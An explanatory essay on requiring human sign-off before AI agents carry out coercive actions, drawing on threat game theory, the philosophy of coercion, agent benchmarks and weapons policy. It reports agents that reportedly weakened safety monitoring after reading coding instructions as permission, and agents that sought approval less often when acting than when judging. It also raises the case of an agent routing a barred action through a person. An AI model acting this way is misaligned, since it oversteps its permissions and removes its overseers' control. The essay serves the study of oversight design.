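# Human authorization before AI agents carry out coercive actions

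## Threats, credibility and the decision to carry them out

An AI agent that negotiates or enforces terms for someone may threaten the other side with harm. If the other side refuses, the agent has to either carry out the threat or drop it. Under a sign-off requirement, the agent may not carry out a coercive action until a named human approves it. Economists and strategists studied this decision long before AI agents existed, mostly in the context of strikes, blackmail and nuclear war, and the basic terms still come from their work.

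### A supply dispute

For example, a firm makes parts and sells them to a smaller partner, which orders through the firm's online system. The firm is using an AI agent to negotiate next year's terms with the partner. On Monday the agent writes that it will cut off the partner's access to the system unless the partner accepts the new terms by Friday. On Friday the partner refuses, and the agent must either cut off the access or leave it on.

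The firm is the principal, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI agent acts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of agent as software that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. That last condition is hard to apply on Friday, because the firm asked for better terms and may never have thought about whether it expected its agent to shut out a customer to get them.

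The partner is the target. Cutting its access would be a coercive action, which is a harm, or a step towards one, meant to change or punish another party's choice. If the agent goes ahead, the result is an executed threat. Under a sign-off requirement, the agent would first need approval from a human reviewer, who could be the firm's owner or someone the owner appoints, such as the head of sales.

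The firm can get its terms only if the partner accepts them, so cutting the access does not secure them. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of conflict on this difference between taking something and making someone give it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he argues that harm works as coercion only if the victim can see it coming and can avoid it by giving way, so "successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out". By Friday evening the firm's threat has failed at its main purpose, and whatever the agent does next needs another justification.

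### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, while compellence, a term Schelling adopted in *The Art of Commitment*, uses one to bring an action about. The agent's message to the partner is compellence because the partner has to do something by Friday. A warning that the partner would lose access if it resold parts to a competitor would have been deterrence.

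The two differ most in timing. A deterrent threat can stand for years, and the threatener has to decide whether to carry it out only if the target crosses the line. A compellent threat needs a deadline. Schelling observes that the target cannot comply if it has too little time and has no need to if it has too much. When the deadline passes, the threatener has to make the next move. This difference affects when a reviewer must be available to sign off. The firm chose the Friday deadline itself, so it can schedule a reviewer for that day, but a request to approve punishing a reseller could come at any time.

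Every threat also needs an assurance. The partner must believe that it will keep its access if it signs, and that the agent will not then make a second demand. If it doubts this, it has a reason to refuse the demand even if it fully believes the threat. Schelling thought such assurances were harder to give for compellence than for deterrence, because a deterrer shows its good faith every day that it leaves a well-behaved target alone.

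A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses. Credibility depends on the target's beliefs, so a target may fully believe a bluff or dismiss a sincere threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, pointed out that threats are usually somewhat implausible because the threatener would lose something by carrying them out. The firm would lose the partner's orders and perhaps face a lawsuit, and the partner knows this.

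### The threat game

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies conflict between advanced AI systems, and *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out its research agenda. A small model from the group gives a precise version of the problem as a game with three steps. First, the threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it.

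The agenda gives illustrative payoffs for a simplified version of the game in which each side makes a single choice. It doesn't include payoffs for the case where the target refuses and the threatener doesn't carry out the threat. It is natural to assume 0 for each side, since no resources change hands and nobody suffers the threatened harm, but this ignores any embarrassment to the threatener.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
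|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target yields | −5 | 5 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener executes | −10 | −2 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener drops it (assumed) | 0 | 0 |

In the supply dispute, if the partner accepts the new terms, the firm gains 5 and the partner loses 5, so the total is zero. If the agent carries out the threat to cut off access, the partner loses 10 and the firm loses 2, for a combined loss of 12. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares this structure to bargaining over gains from trade, because a payment that averts the harm leaves both parties better off than they would be if the harm occurred.

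We can work out what sensible players would do by starting at the end, when the partner has refused and the firm is deciding afresh whether to execute its threat. Executing it gives the firm a payoff of −2, and dropping it gives 0. Since executing it cannot undo the refusal, the firm drops the threat.

One step earlier, the partner decides whether to yield, and it can work out that the firm would let the threat lapse. The partner would lose 5 by yielding and nothing by refusing, so it refuses.

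At the first step, the firm can therefore foresee that a threat will bring it 0, the same as no threat. If making the threat uses up any goodwill or lawyers' time, the firm does better not to make it.

Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Subgame perfection also requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every later point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Suppose the firm plans to threaten and then execute, and the partner plans to yield. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, because the partner prefers −5 to −10 and the firm gets its 5 without having to execute. But after a refusal, executing would leave the firm 2 worse off than dropping the threat, so the plans are not subgame perfect. Reinhard Selten developed this kind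 of test, and the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* justifies it on the grounds that threats supporting an equilibrium are often empty, since the player who made them would have no interest in carrying them out.

The conclusion depends on the partner being certain that the firm will drop the threat. Suppose instead that the partner thinks the firm will carry it out with probability *q*. The partner then loses 10*q* on average by refusing and 5 by yielding, so it yields if it thinks the firm is more likely than not to carry out the threat (*q* > 1/2).

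### Why threateners want to bind themselves

The firm's trouble comes from its freedom to reconsider. If the partner knew that the agent would cut the access on Friday regardless of what anyone at the firm then thought, it would face a choice between −5 and −10, and it would yield. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that someone who makes a threat of this sort has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because he gains from the threat and not from its execution. In the example above, the firm could bind itself by removing its option to drop the threat, or by attaching a penalty greater than 2 to dropping it.

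A firm still takes a risk when it binds itself to carry out a threat. It gets 5 if the partner yields and −2 if the partner does not, so binding itself is worthwhile whenever the chance of yielding is greater than two in seven, about 29 per cent. A firm that considers only its own payoffs would therefore accept a large risk of the outcome that is worst for both sides.

Schelling's essay contains the best argument for binding, which is that the more certain the punishment, the less often anyone has to inflict it. It also shows where the argument fails. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter. Each letter binds its writer on signing, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions. Clifton makes a similar point about the payoff table, which has two equilibria. In one, the threatener threatens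 and the target gives in. In the other, the target would refuse and the threatener makes no threat. If each side plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out. This could happen innocently in the supply dispute if the partner's board resolved on Wednesday to accept no new terms this year, before hearing about the agent's message.

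AI agents may be easier to bind to their threats than people are. In his research agenda, Clifton expects that advanced AI systems may be able to inspect one another's workings, modify themselves and build elaborate commitment devices. An agent running on a fixed rule does not reconsider when the time comes to carry out a threat, and a partner that can verify the rule knows this. Clifton notes that AI could also make threats less credible, because a machine lacks the signs of anger by which people show that they mean what they say.

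### When a fresh decision still ends in execution

The game describes a single encounter between two calculating parties, but a firm with forty partners also has later disputes to consider. If cutting off one partner persuades even one other to yield later when it would have refused, the firm has given up 2 to gain 5. The agenda lists repeatedly carrying out threats as one way for a threatener to become credible. The reputation argument breaks down if everyone knows which dispute will be the last, because the firm will have no reputation left to protect in it and will drop its threat. Carrying out a threat in the dispute before that would not protect its reputation either, and the same applies to each earlier dispute, back to the first. However, businesses often punish early challengers anyway, and most firms do not know which dispute will be their last.

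People also punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. The standard evidence is the ultimatum game, explained in a footnote to the version of the agenda serialised by the Effective Altruism Foundation. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Under subgame perfection, the first player offers a tiny share and the second accepts it. In experiments, people typically reject splits they find unfair. Clifton considers a rejection equivalent to carrying out the threat in the game above, since the player gives up something to hurt the other. He expects that systems with humans in them may keep this habit. It is much less clear how far the habit extends to a sales director spending the firm's money, and the agenda treats the effect of higher stakes as an open question.

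### What a sign-off requirement changes

A sign-off requirement adds a human decision at the last step of the game. Suppose the agent would cut the partner's access automatically once Friday's deadline passed. Without the requirement, the partner's refusal leads directly to payoffs of −10 and −2. With it, the agent must ask a reviewer, who compares −2 for cutting access with 0 for leaving it on after the partner has already refused. A reviewer who cares only about this dispute leaves the access on. The pause also lets the reviewer check whether the partner really refused or sent an acceptance that nobody has read yet.

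Requiring human sign-off makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise have carried out the threat. An agent that recalculated on Friday using the firm's own payoffs would drop the threat unprompted, and asking a human would only add delay. The case for sign-off therefore depends on there being agents that carry out threats their principals would drop if they reconsidered.

If the partner also knows about the rule, it reasons as the target did in the unbound game. During the Cold War, Schelling worried that the Soviet Union would expect the American government to reconsider and give it what his children called "one more chance". A sign-off requirement makes reconsidering mandatory. If the requirement lowers the partner's estimate of the chance that the threat is carried out from above one half to below it, a partner that would have yielded now refuses, and after each refusal a reviewer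 might still approve the threatened action. But a firm that expects refusals has less reason to make threats. The payoffs alone do not determine which effect is larger.

The agenda discusses AI delegates, powerful systems that act for the humans who control them, and the question of how to limit interactions between humans and their delegates to minimise the risks from threats. It does not work out a sign-off rule. Such a rule would limit these interactions by confining the human's part to one defined moment, but it would also guarantee that a human can be reached at that moment, and the partner may try to reach that person first.

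Much depends on facts that the game leaves out. Somebody has to decide which of an agent's actions count as coercive and what counts as approving one. The reviewer in the model only compares two numbers, but a real reviewer might approve out of anger or for the sake of the firm's reputation, give in to pressure from a partner, or approve because the agent recommended it and it was late on a Friday.

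## Which actions count as coercive, and what counts as authorization

The firm's agent does many things that its customers dislike, such as turning down orders, charging late fees, raising prices and blocking logins that look suspicious. A reviewer who had to approve all of this would soon stop reading the requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this consent fatigue and warns that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people who face that many prompts begin to approve them by reflex. A sign-off requirement must therefore define the few actions worth a person's time, in terms the agent can apply before it acts.

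### Nozick's account of coercion

Most modern philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and tells them that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it the worse choice. The other person believes this and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

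On this account, an attempt counts as coercion only if it succeeds. When the partner refuses the new terms on Friday, the firm has only attempted to coerce it, and cutting off its access afterwards does not coerce anyone. Yet the reviewer is there to approve or refuse that cutoff. Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many theorists have dropped the success condition. They treat coercion as a technique for controlling other people, which someone can use without getting the result.

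Nozick's account also covers only threats, so under it an agent that disables a rival's computers without warning has not coerced the rival either. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects to this limit and returns to an older view. For him, coercion is the use of a large power advantage to limit what someone else can do, whether by threatening them or by disabling them directly. His central examples include arrest and imprisonment, which Nozick's followers mostly leave out.

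Anderson's view suits automated systems, because software can often shut someone out without sending a message. It is less useful for distinguishing punishment from ordinary security, because a firewall also uses superior control over a system to stop somebody from acting.

### What the target was entitled to expect

A threat and an offer can use the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. Which one it is depends on the baseline, the listener's situation without the proposal. The robber would make a listener who refuses worse off than that baseline, while a patient who doesn't pay the company is no worse off than if it had offered nothing.

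Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what ought to happen, and the two meanings give different results in one of his own examples. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave predicts, because the owner would otherwise beat him, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

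The same ambiguity affects the supply dispute, because the agent's message would read the same whether or not the contract was still in force. If the current contract runs until December and gives the partner the right to order online, cutting off access in October takes away something the firm owes the partner. If the contract ended in September and the firm has left the access open as a favour, the message looks more like an offer to continue on new terms.

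Harry Frankfurt argued that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as a baseline. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates his objection with a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's own contribution before the comparison.

David Zimmerman raised a different difficulty. He imagined a destitute person on an island whose only job offer pays just enough to live on. The job is better than nothing, but if the employer also stops people from building boats to leave, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because the worker would have better choices without that interference.

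Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion*, which the encyclopedia treats as the standard work, uses an openly moral test. A proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than they ought to be, and a threat is coercive only if the person has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test explains many cases well, but it would be risky to give to an agent. The agent would have to decide whether its principal was wronging the partner, which is a large part of what the reviewer is supposed to judge. If the agent wrongly decided that its principal was in the right, it would not ask for authorization.

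A moral test also handles justified coercion badly. Kiener describes a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The threat is legitimate, but theorists who define coercion without moral terms still count it as coercion. A sign-off requirement should also cover legitimate threats, since the reviewer can approve them.

### A definition that an agent can apply

These arguments suggest a definition with a harm test and a purpose test. An action passes the harm test if it leaves the target worse off than the target would be if the agent left it alone and the principal kept its commitments. An action passes the purpose test if the agent takes it to change the target's choice or to punish the target for a choice. An action that passes both tests is coercive, even if no threat came first, the target didn't give in, or the action was justified.

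The harm test uses Frankfurt's subtraction and also considers what the principal owes. The slave owner's beating and the employer's ban on boats both count as harms under it. A cautious principal would count a settled practice among its commitments if the target has come to rely on it, such as online access that has stayed open for years after a contract ended. This follows Nozick in using the baseline the target prefers. Including a case by mistake takes some of the reviewer's time, but the partner could lose its business if a case is wrongly left out.

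The philosopher Grant Lamond argues that the distinctive feature of a coercive threat is the proposal to do something because the other person does not want it done. To apply the purpose test, an agent could therefore ask whether its principal would still want the action if the target didn't mind it. In the supply dispute, cutting the access lowers the firm's payoff by 2. If the partner didn't mind, the firm would lose 2 and gain nothing, so the action makes sense only as pressure or punishment. By contrast, a firm that stops shipping parts to a customer who never pays saves the parts regardless of how the customer feels.

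Purposes are harder to check than payoffs, and an agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong. A designer could add a test based on observable behavior. The agent would treat an action as coercive if it had told the target that the action depends on the target's choice, unless a contract already provides for the action.

### Refusals, defence and agreed penalties

If the firm declines to sign a contract for next year, the partner keeps everything the firm owes it, so the refusal fails the harm test. The encyclopedia likewise treats it as ordinary commerce to fire workers who shirk or cut off electricity to customers who refuse to pay. Michael Gorr suggested always setting the baseline by the recipient's preferences. Under that rule, both would count as coercive threats, since workers, for example, would prefer to be paid for doing nothing.

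A refusal is coercive when it withholds something that already belongs to the other side. One example from the literature is a dry cleaner who won't return a customer's laundry unless she pays an unjust extra $10. Joan McGregor argues that a stronger party can also coerce through bargaining power alone, if the weaker party has nobody else to deal with and the stronger one controls whether the weaker one suffers a serious harm. On her view, driving a very hard bargain with a partner that can't buy its parts elsewhere could be coercion. The harm test does not cover such dealings, so a principal who agrees with McGregor would have to add them to the list.

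Self-defence and denial are not coercive under the purpose test. Denial blocks an attack, and it works even if the attacker never changes its mind. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones, which destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more casualties than letting a supervised system fire within a fraction of a second. Self-defence may also injure the attacker, but it is not coercive as long as the harm is part of stopping the attack. Any harm the agent adds after the attack has ended is punishment, which makes the attacker suffer for the attack.

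A penalty that both sides agreed to also falls outside the definition. If the partner signed a contract with a late fee of 2 per cent a month, charging the fee leaves it no worse off than the contract provides. This holds only if the agent applies the clause as written. Many contracts let a supplier suspend service in certain circumstances, and an agent could use that right to win an unrelated concession. Kiener describes a parallel case in which someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but using the report as leverage puts undue pressure on the person.

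Deception needs a separate rule, because an agent that must get approval before punishing the partner might still mislead it without approval. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that coercion leaves the victim able to decide and relies on the victim sensibly picking the only acceptable option, while manipulation damages the victim's ability to decide.

### Five hard cases

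Suppose the firm's agent also buys steel, and a supplier is late. If payment is due on delivery and nothing has arrived, the firm owes nothing and the agent can hold on to the money without asking. But if the steel arrived a week late and the invoice is now due, refusing to pay it to make the supplier hurry with the next order is coercive, much like keeping the laundry, and needs sign-off.

In the second case, an agent tells a furniture seller that it will post a truthful bad review unless the seller gives a refund, and the seller refuses. Philosophers disagree about such threats. Mitchell Berman holds that a threat is wrongful only if the threatened act is wrongful, and posting an honest review is not. Stephen White replies that the threat can still be unfair because it makes the seller responsible for preventing the review. The firm doesn't need to settle this argument. The agent needs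 sign-off to post the review because the seller will lose business it would have kept if the agent had left it alone, and because the agent is posting the review in response to the refusal.

An agent that reviews every purchase can post a review without asking, because the review doesn't depend on what the seller chooses. It can also pass on a warning that other customers are unhappy. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, distinguishes threats from warnings about harm from other sources. But the definition gives an awkward result when an agent that reviews everyone offers to stay silent in return for a refund. The agent would have posted the bad review anyway, so this counts as an offer, even though the seller may feel as much pressure as they would from a threat. A principal who dislikes that result should add such offers to the list explicitly.

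When a bank's agent freezes an account under a fraud rule, the customer may be unable to pay the rent. Under Anderson's definition this could well count as coercion, since the bank uses its control over the account to stop the customer from acting. Under the purpose test it is denial if the freeze is meant only to stop money from leaving the account. If the bank then keeps the account frozen until the customer pays a disputed fee, the freeze becomes coercive under that test too.

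The bank could let the agent freeze an account immediately but require a person to approve any freeze that lasts longer than, say, a day. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, similarly suggests that agents in general could periodically time out until a human reviews and reauthorizes them. Fraud rules also catch innocent customers, which is a reason for human review whatever the purpose of the freeze. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security avoids the question of purpose by listing actions, such as seizures and denials of benefits, for which its staff may not rely solely on AI.

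The firm's agent might also detect a cyber intrusion. Blocking the attacker's traffic is denial, and the agent can do that at once. Disabling the server that the traffic came from causes harm outside the firm's network. If blocking has already stopped the intrusion, disabling the server can only punish the attacker or discourage another attempt, so it needs sign-off. If blocking has failed, disabling the server may count as self-defence, but that alone should not exempt it from sign-off, because attackers often work through machines they have taken over, and the server might belong to a hospital.

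Finally, suppose the partner rejects a price rise of 5 per cent and the agent then asks for 7. The partner is worse off than before it refused, but the firm never owed it the earlier offer, and the partner can still walk away with everything it had. The agent has made a poorer offer, as Frankfurt's merchant did, so it needs no sign-off, even if it raised its demand to teach the partner to accept first offers. It would need sign-off if it applied the 7 per cent to parts that the partner had already ordered at an agreed price.

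An agent will often be unsure whether an action is coercive. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that meet four conditions on meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. More severe actions require more confidence that all four conditions hold. For example, being 90 per cent sure might be enough to charge a late fee but not to shut down a server. A sign-off requirement is stricter about clearly coercive actions, which the agent may not take alone however confident it is.

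### What counts as authorization

On Friday evening, the head of sales gets a message from the agent asking to "proceed with enforcement" and taps yes. Whether this authorizes the agent to cut off the partner depends on who answered, what they agreed to, what they knew, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have said no.

The approval has to come from a named person with the authority to give it. If it comes from a shared inbox, people may be unable to tell afterwards who approved the action, or whether another AI agent did.

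That person must approve a specific act, such as suspending this partner's online ordering from six o'clock until the partner signs or the reviewer reverses the decision. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that authorization should be explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, so that permission for one task doesn't extend to others. It also recommends extra confirmation for messages and transactions that materially affect third parties, which would cover many non-coercive actions.

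Agents make specificity harder because they try again when something fails. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one task may set off many smaller actions and fallback attempts, and that withdrawing consent partway through may not apply to all of them. If the command to suspend online ordering fails, an agent might instead cancel the partner's open orders, which the head of sales never approved.

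The reviewer also needs accurate information and enough context to understand what the action will do, which Shavit and colleagues identify as a key difficulty. For a coercive action, the reviewer should know what the target did, what the agent threatened, what the harm would be and what else the firm could do. The agent usually summarizes these facts for the reviewer. If it has misread the partner's reply, its summary will repeat the mistake, so the reviewer should see the reply itself.

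Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly, and they raise minimum review times as a possible remedy. The firm could require at least an hour of review for any decision to suspend a customer.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. If they refuse, the partner's access must stay on, and the agent must not keep asking until they agree or seek out a reviewer more likely to approve. The reviewer must also be free from coercion, which can invalidate consent. Kiener notes that the threat has to be serious enough, and that a threat to break someone's window may not invalidate their consent to a contract. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who expects an irritated email from their boss for refusing has still authorized the action, but one who expects to lose their job may not have.

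### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use three phrases to describe human involvement, which The Cipher Brief's piece defines for weapons. With a human in the loop, the system uses force only after a human authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system can act without authorization, but a human supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without authorization, supervision or intervention.

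The difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" matters most when the human does nothing. Suppose the head of sales is away when the Friday deadline passes. With a human in the loop, the partner keeps its access, whereas with a human on the loop, the agent cuts it off and the head of sales finds out later. A sign-off requirement puts the reviewer in the loop, so silence has to count as a refusal.

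When people talk about human oversight, they often blur the distinction between having to approve an action and being able to stop it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes systems that an operator supervises. A weapon whose attacks a human can stop but does not have to approve is therefore autonomous under this definition.

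Even a human in the loop may have no real chance to decide. The Cipher Brief's piece describes Ukraine's Avengers system, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for humans to validate. One analyst working around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each. The piece raises the question of when validation becomes merely nominal.

### How an instruction becomes permission

A firm might tell its agent to "get better terms and be firm", and the agent could read this as permission to cut off a partner, although nobody at the firm intended that. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

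*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how AI models interpret the limits of an instruction. It has 156 short scenarios, and in each the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, the agent can move a meeting. The user says "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" in one version, and in the other asks the agent only to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. All ten models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to choose the action when the user had not asked for it.

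In that test, the models were judging an action that someone else had proposed. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had when judging, and for one the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. A firm that tests its agent by asking whether it would seek approval may therefore overestimate how often it will.

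People also disagree about what an instruction permits. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios, and at least two of them favoured acting in 8 of the 12 cases where the user had not asked for the action. If a company and its agent disagree about what "be firm" allows, the wording alone may not show who is right.

Explicit rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled the correct decision, they scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent on an accuracy measure that weights each type of answer equally. This favours naming the actions that need approval, such as suspending a customer's access or withholding a payment that is due, over telling the agent to ask before doing anything coercive.

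The list should also cover an agent's attempts to get the same result through someone else. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it. The firm's agent might ask the IT desk to close the partner's account, and the IT desk might assume the head of sales had already agreed.

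## Who has proposed or adopted sign-off for coercive actions

People who write about AI agents often recommend human approval, but mostly to catch serious mistakes, and an agent that cuts off a partner to punish it may not be making a mistake. The existing rules closest to a sign-off requirement cover weapons, because governments have argued for more than a decade about whether a machine may use force without a person's prior approval.

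### Proposals for AI agents

In his 2020 research agenda, Clifton treats the subject as an open question. He singles out threats that AI delegates, or people using AI, make against one another. Some target what the delegate is working towards, for example by threatening to destroy its resources. Others target what its human overseer values for its own sake, and Clifton thinks these might be much worse. He also asks about limiting interactions between humans and their delegates. Requiring sign-off is one possible answer, but another is a rule that keeps the human out of the dispute altogether, so that the other side has nobody to threaten.

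The agenda's closest thing to practical guidance is its discussion of a manual for people who oversee AI delegates. Clifton suggests that the manual could cover crisis bargaining and surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threats target something its owner doesn't mind losing. A firm could put similar advice in its reviewer's instructions, such as proposing a compromise before approving any punishment.

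Clifton also asks whether research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence, could help explain when people believe an AI system's commitments. In the supply dispute, this question applies to the partner, who has to decide whether the firm's agent will do what it wrote it would do. It is separate from the worry that the firm's own reviewer will approve whatever the agent recommends.

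In a white paper from the time of GPT-4, Shavit and colleagues recommend that users authorize some actions before an agent takes them. They argue that some decisions are too important to leave to an agent if there is even a small chance of error. Their example is a large, irreversible financial transaction. For less important actions, they suggest a log that the user can read afterwards, and they add that these actions should be easier to undo.

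This test would handle the supply dispute badly. The firm can restore the partner's online access in seconds, so an agent that sought approval only for irreversible actions might cut it off without asking, even though the partner could lose a week of business before anyone read the log. The same agent would ask before making a large purchase from a willing seller, which coerces nobody. Shavit and colleagues also ask whether an agent should always need approval to form a legal contract. They don't list retaliation among their examples. They suggest a stricter rule for weapons, which an agent could not control even with a human's approval.

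The extra confirmation proposed in *Delegation Rights* and the confidence thresholds in *Toward a Science of Intent* are closer to sign-off for coercive actions, and the extra confirmation would cover most punishments. But both classify actions by their effects, so a firm that adopted either would still have to add its own test of an action's purpose.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explicitly addresses escalation involving nuclear weapons. He suggests that the United States and China might agree on human involvement in early-warning systems, which detect missile launches, and argues that both countries want to avoid an unintended war. Such an agreement would involve a person when a machine reports an attack, before any decision to retaliate.

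### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case of carrying out a threat, since it can't undo the attack the threat was supposed to prevent. It is also the area where governments have come closest to requiring human sign-off.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, that AI could improve early warning and planning but needs particular care. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

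The word "positive" means that a person must act before a strike can go ahead, so silence does not count as approval. The section also assumes that one particular person, the president, makes the decision. Both features match the sign-off requirement defined earlier. But Congress only declared a policy about what AI "should not compromise", with no penalty or procedure for checking compliance.

Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes the result more strongly in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying it keeps final authorization firmly under human control. Encode also notes that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, so software may still influence what a president believes when deciding.

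In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The agreement was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. Horowitz gives France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as examples of countries that have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States said so in a joint paper in 2022.

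The political scientist Peter Singer doubts that the Biden–Xi agreement changed anyone's behavior. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that it was easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered giving AI the decision to use nuclear weapons. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

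The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a reason to be less confident, because Soviet leaders apparently did consider giving up part of the launch decision, at least in the event of their own deaths. According to most of the accounts that Horowitz summarizes, Perimeter would alert the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and then check for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Historians disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and local commanders still had a role in this account. Still, the system would proceed if the leadership did not respond, which is the opposite of a sign-off requirement.

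### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule on other autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the department must review these weapons to make sure their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners have asked for a stronger standard, which they call meaningful human control.

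The directive does not require anyone to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to find and destroy radars in a certain area for two hours. The commander's judgment in choosing the area, the time and the type of target could satisfy the directive, even if nobody looks at a particular radar before the drone hits it. Under a sign-off requirement, someone would have to approve the strike on each radar first.

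In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The update has to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could meet that requirement by following standing orders, without approval for each attack. The deadline passed on 3 September. In its coverage of a congressional hearing that month, Military Times still treated the 2023 directive as the rule in force, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new one since.

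Pentagon policy may be moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that US forces may eventually have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

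These passages come from a chapter about the future and don't authorize any weapon to fire today. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. When Bloomberg asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, tried to get a stricter rule by contract. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NDTV reports that Anthropic considered the technology not yet reliable enough and thought humans should make the final decision to use force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted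 that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, and the company sued.

Trump's June memorandum applies the government's position in that argument to other suppliers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer that sells to the US military will therefore find it difficult to insist on human approval that the military does not want.

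### Britain's review

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in decisions about targets. People have generally read this to mean that a human decides whether to kill, but TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* objects that "appropriate" could mean almost anything.

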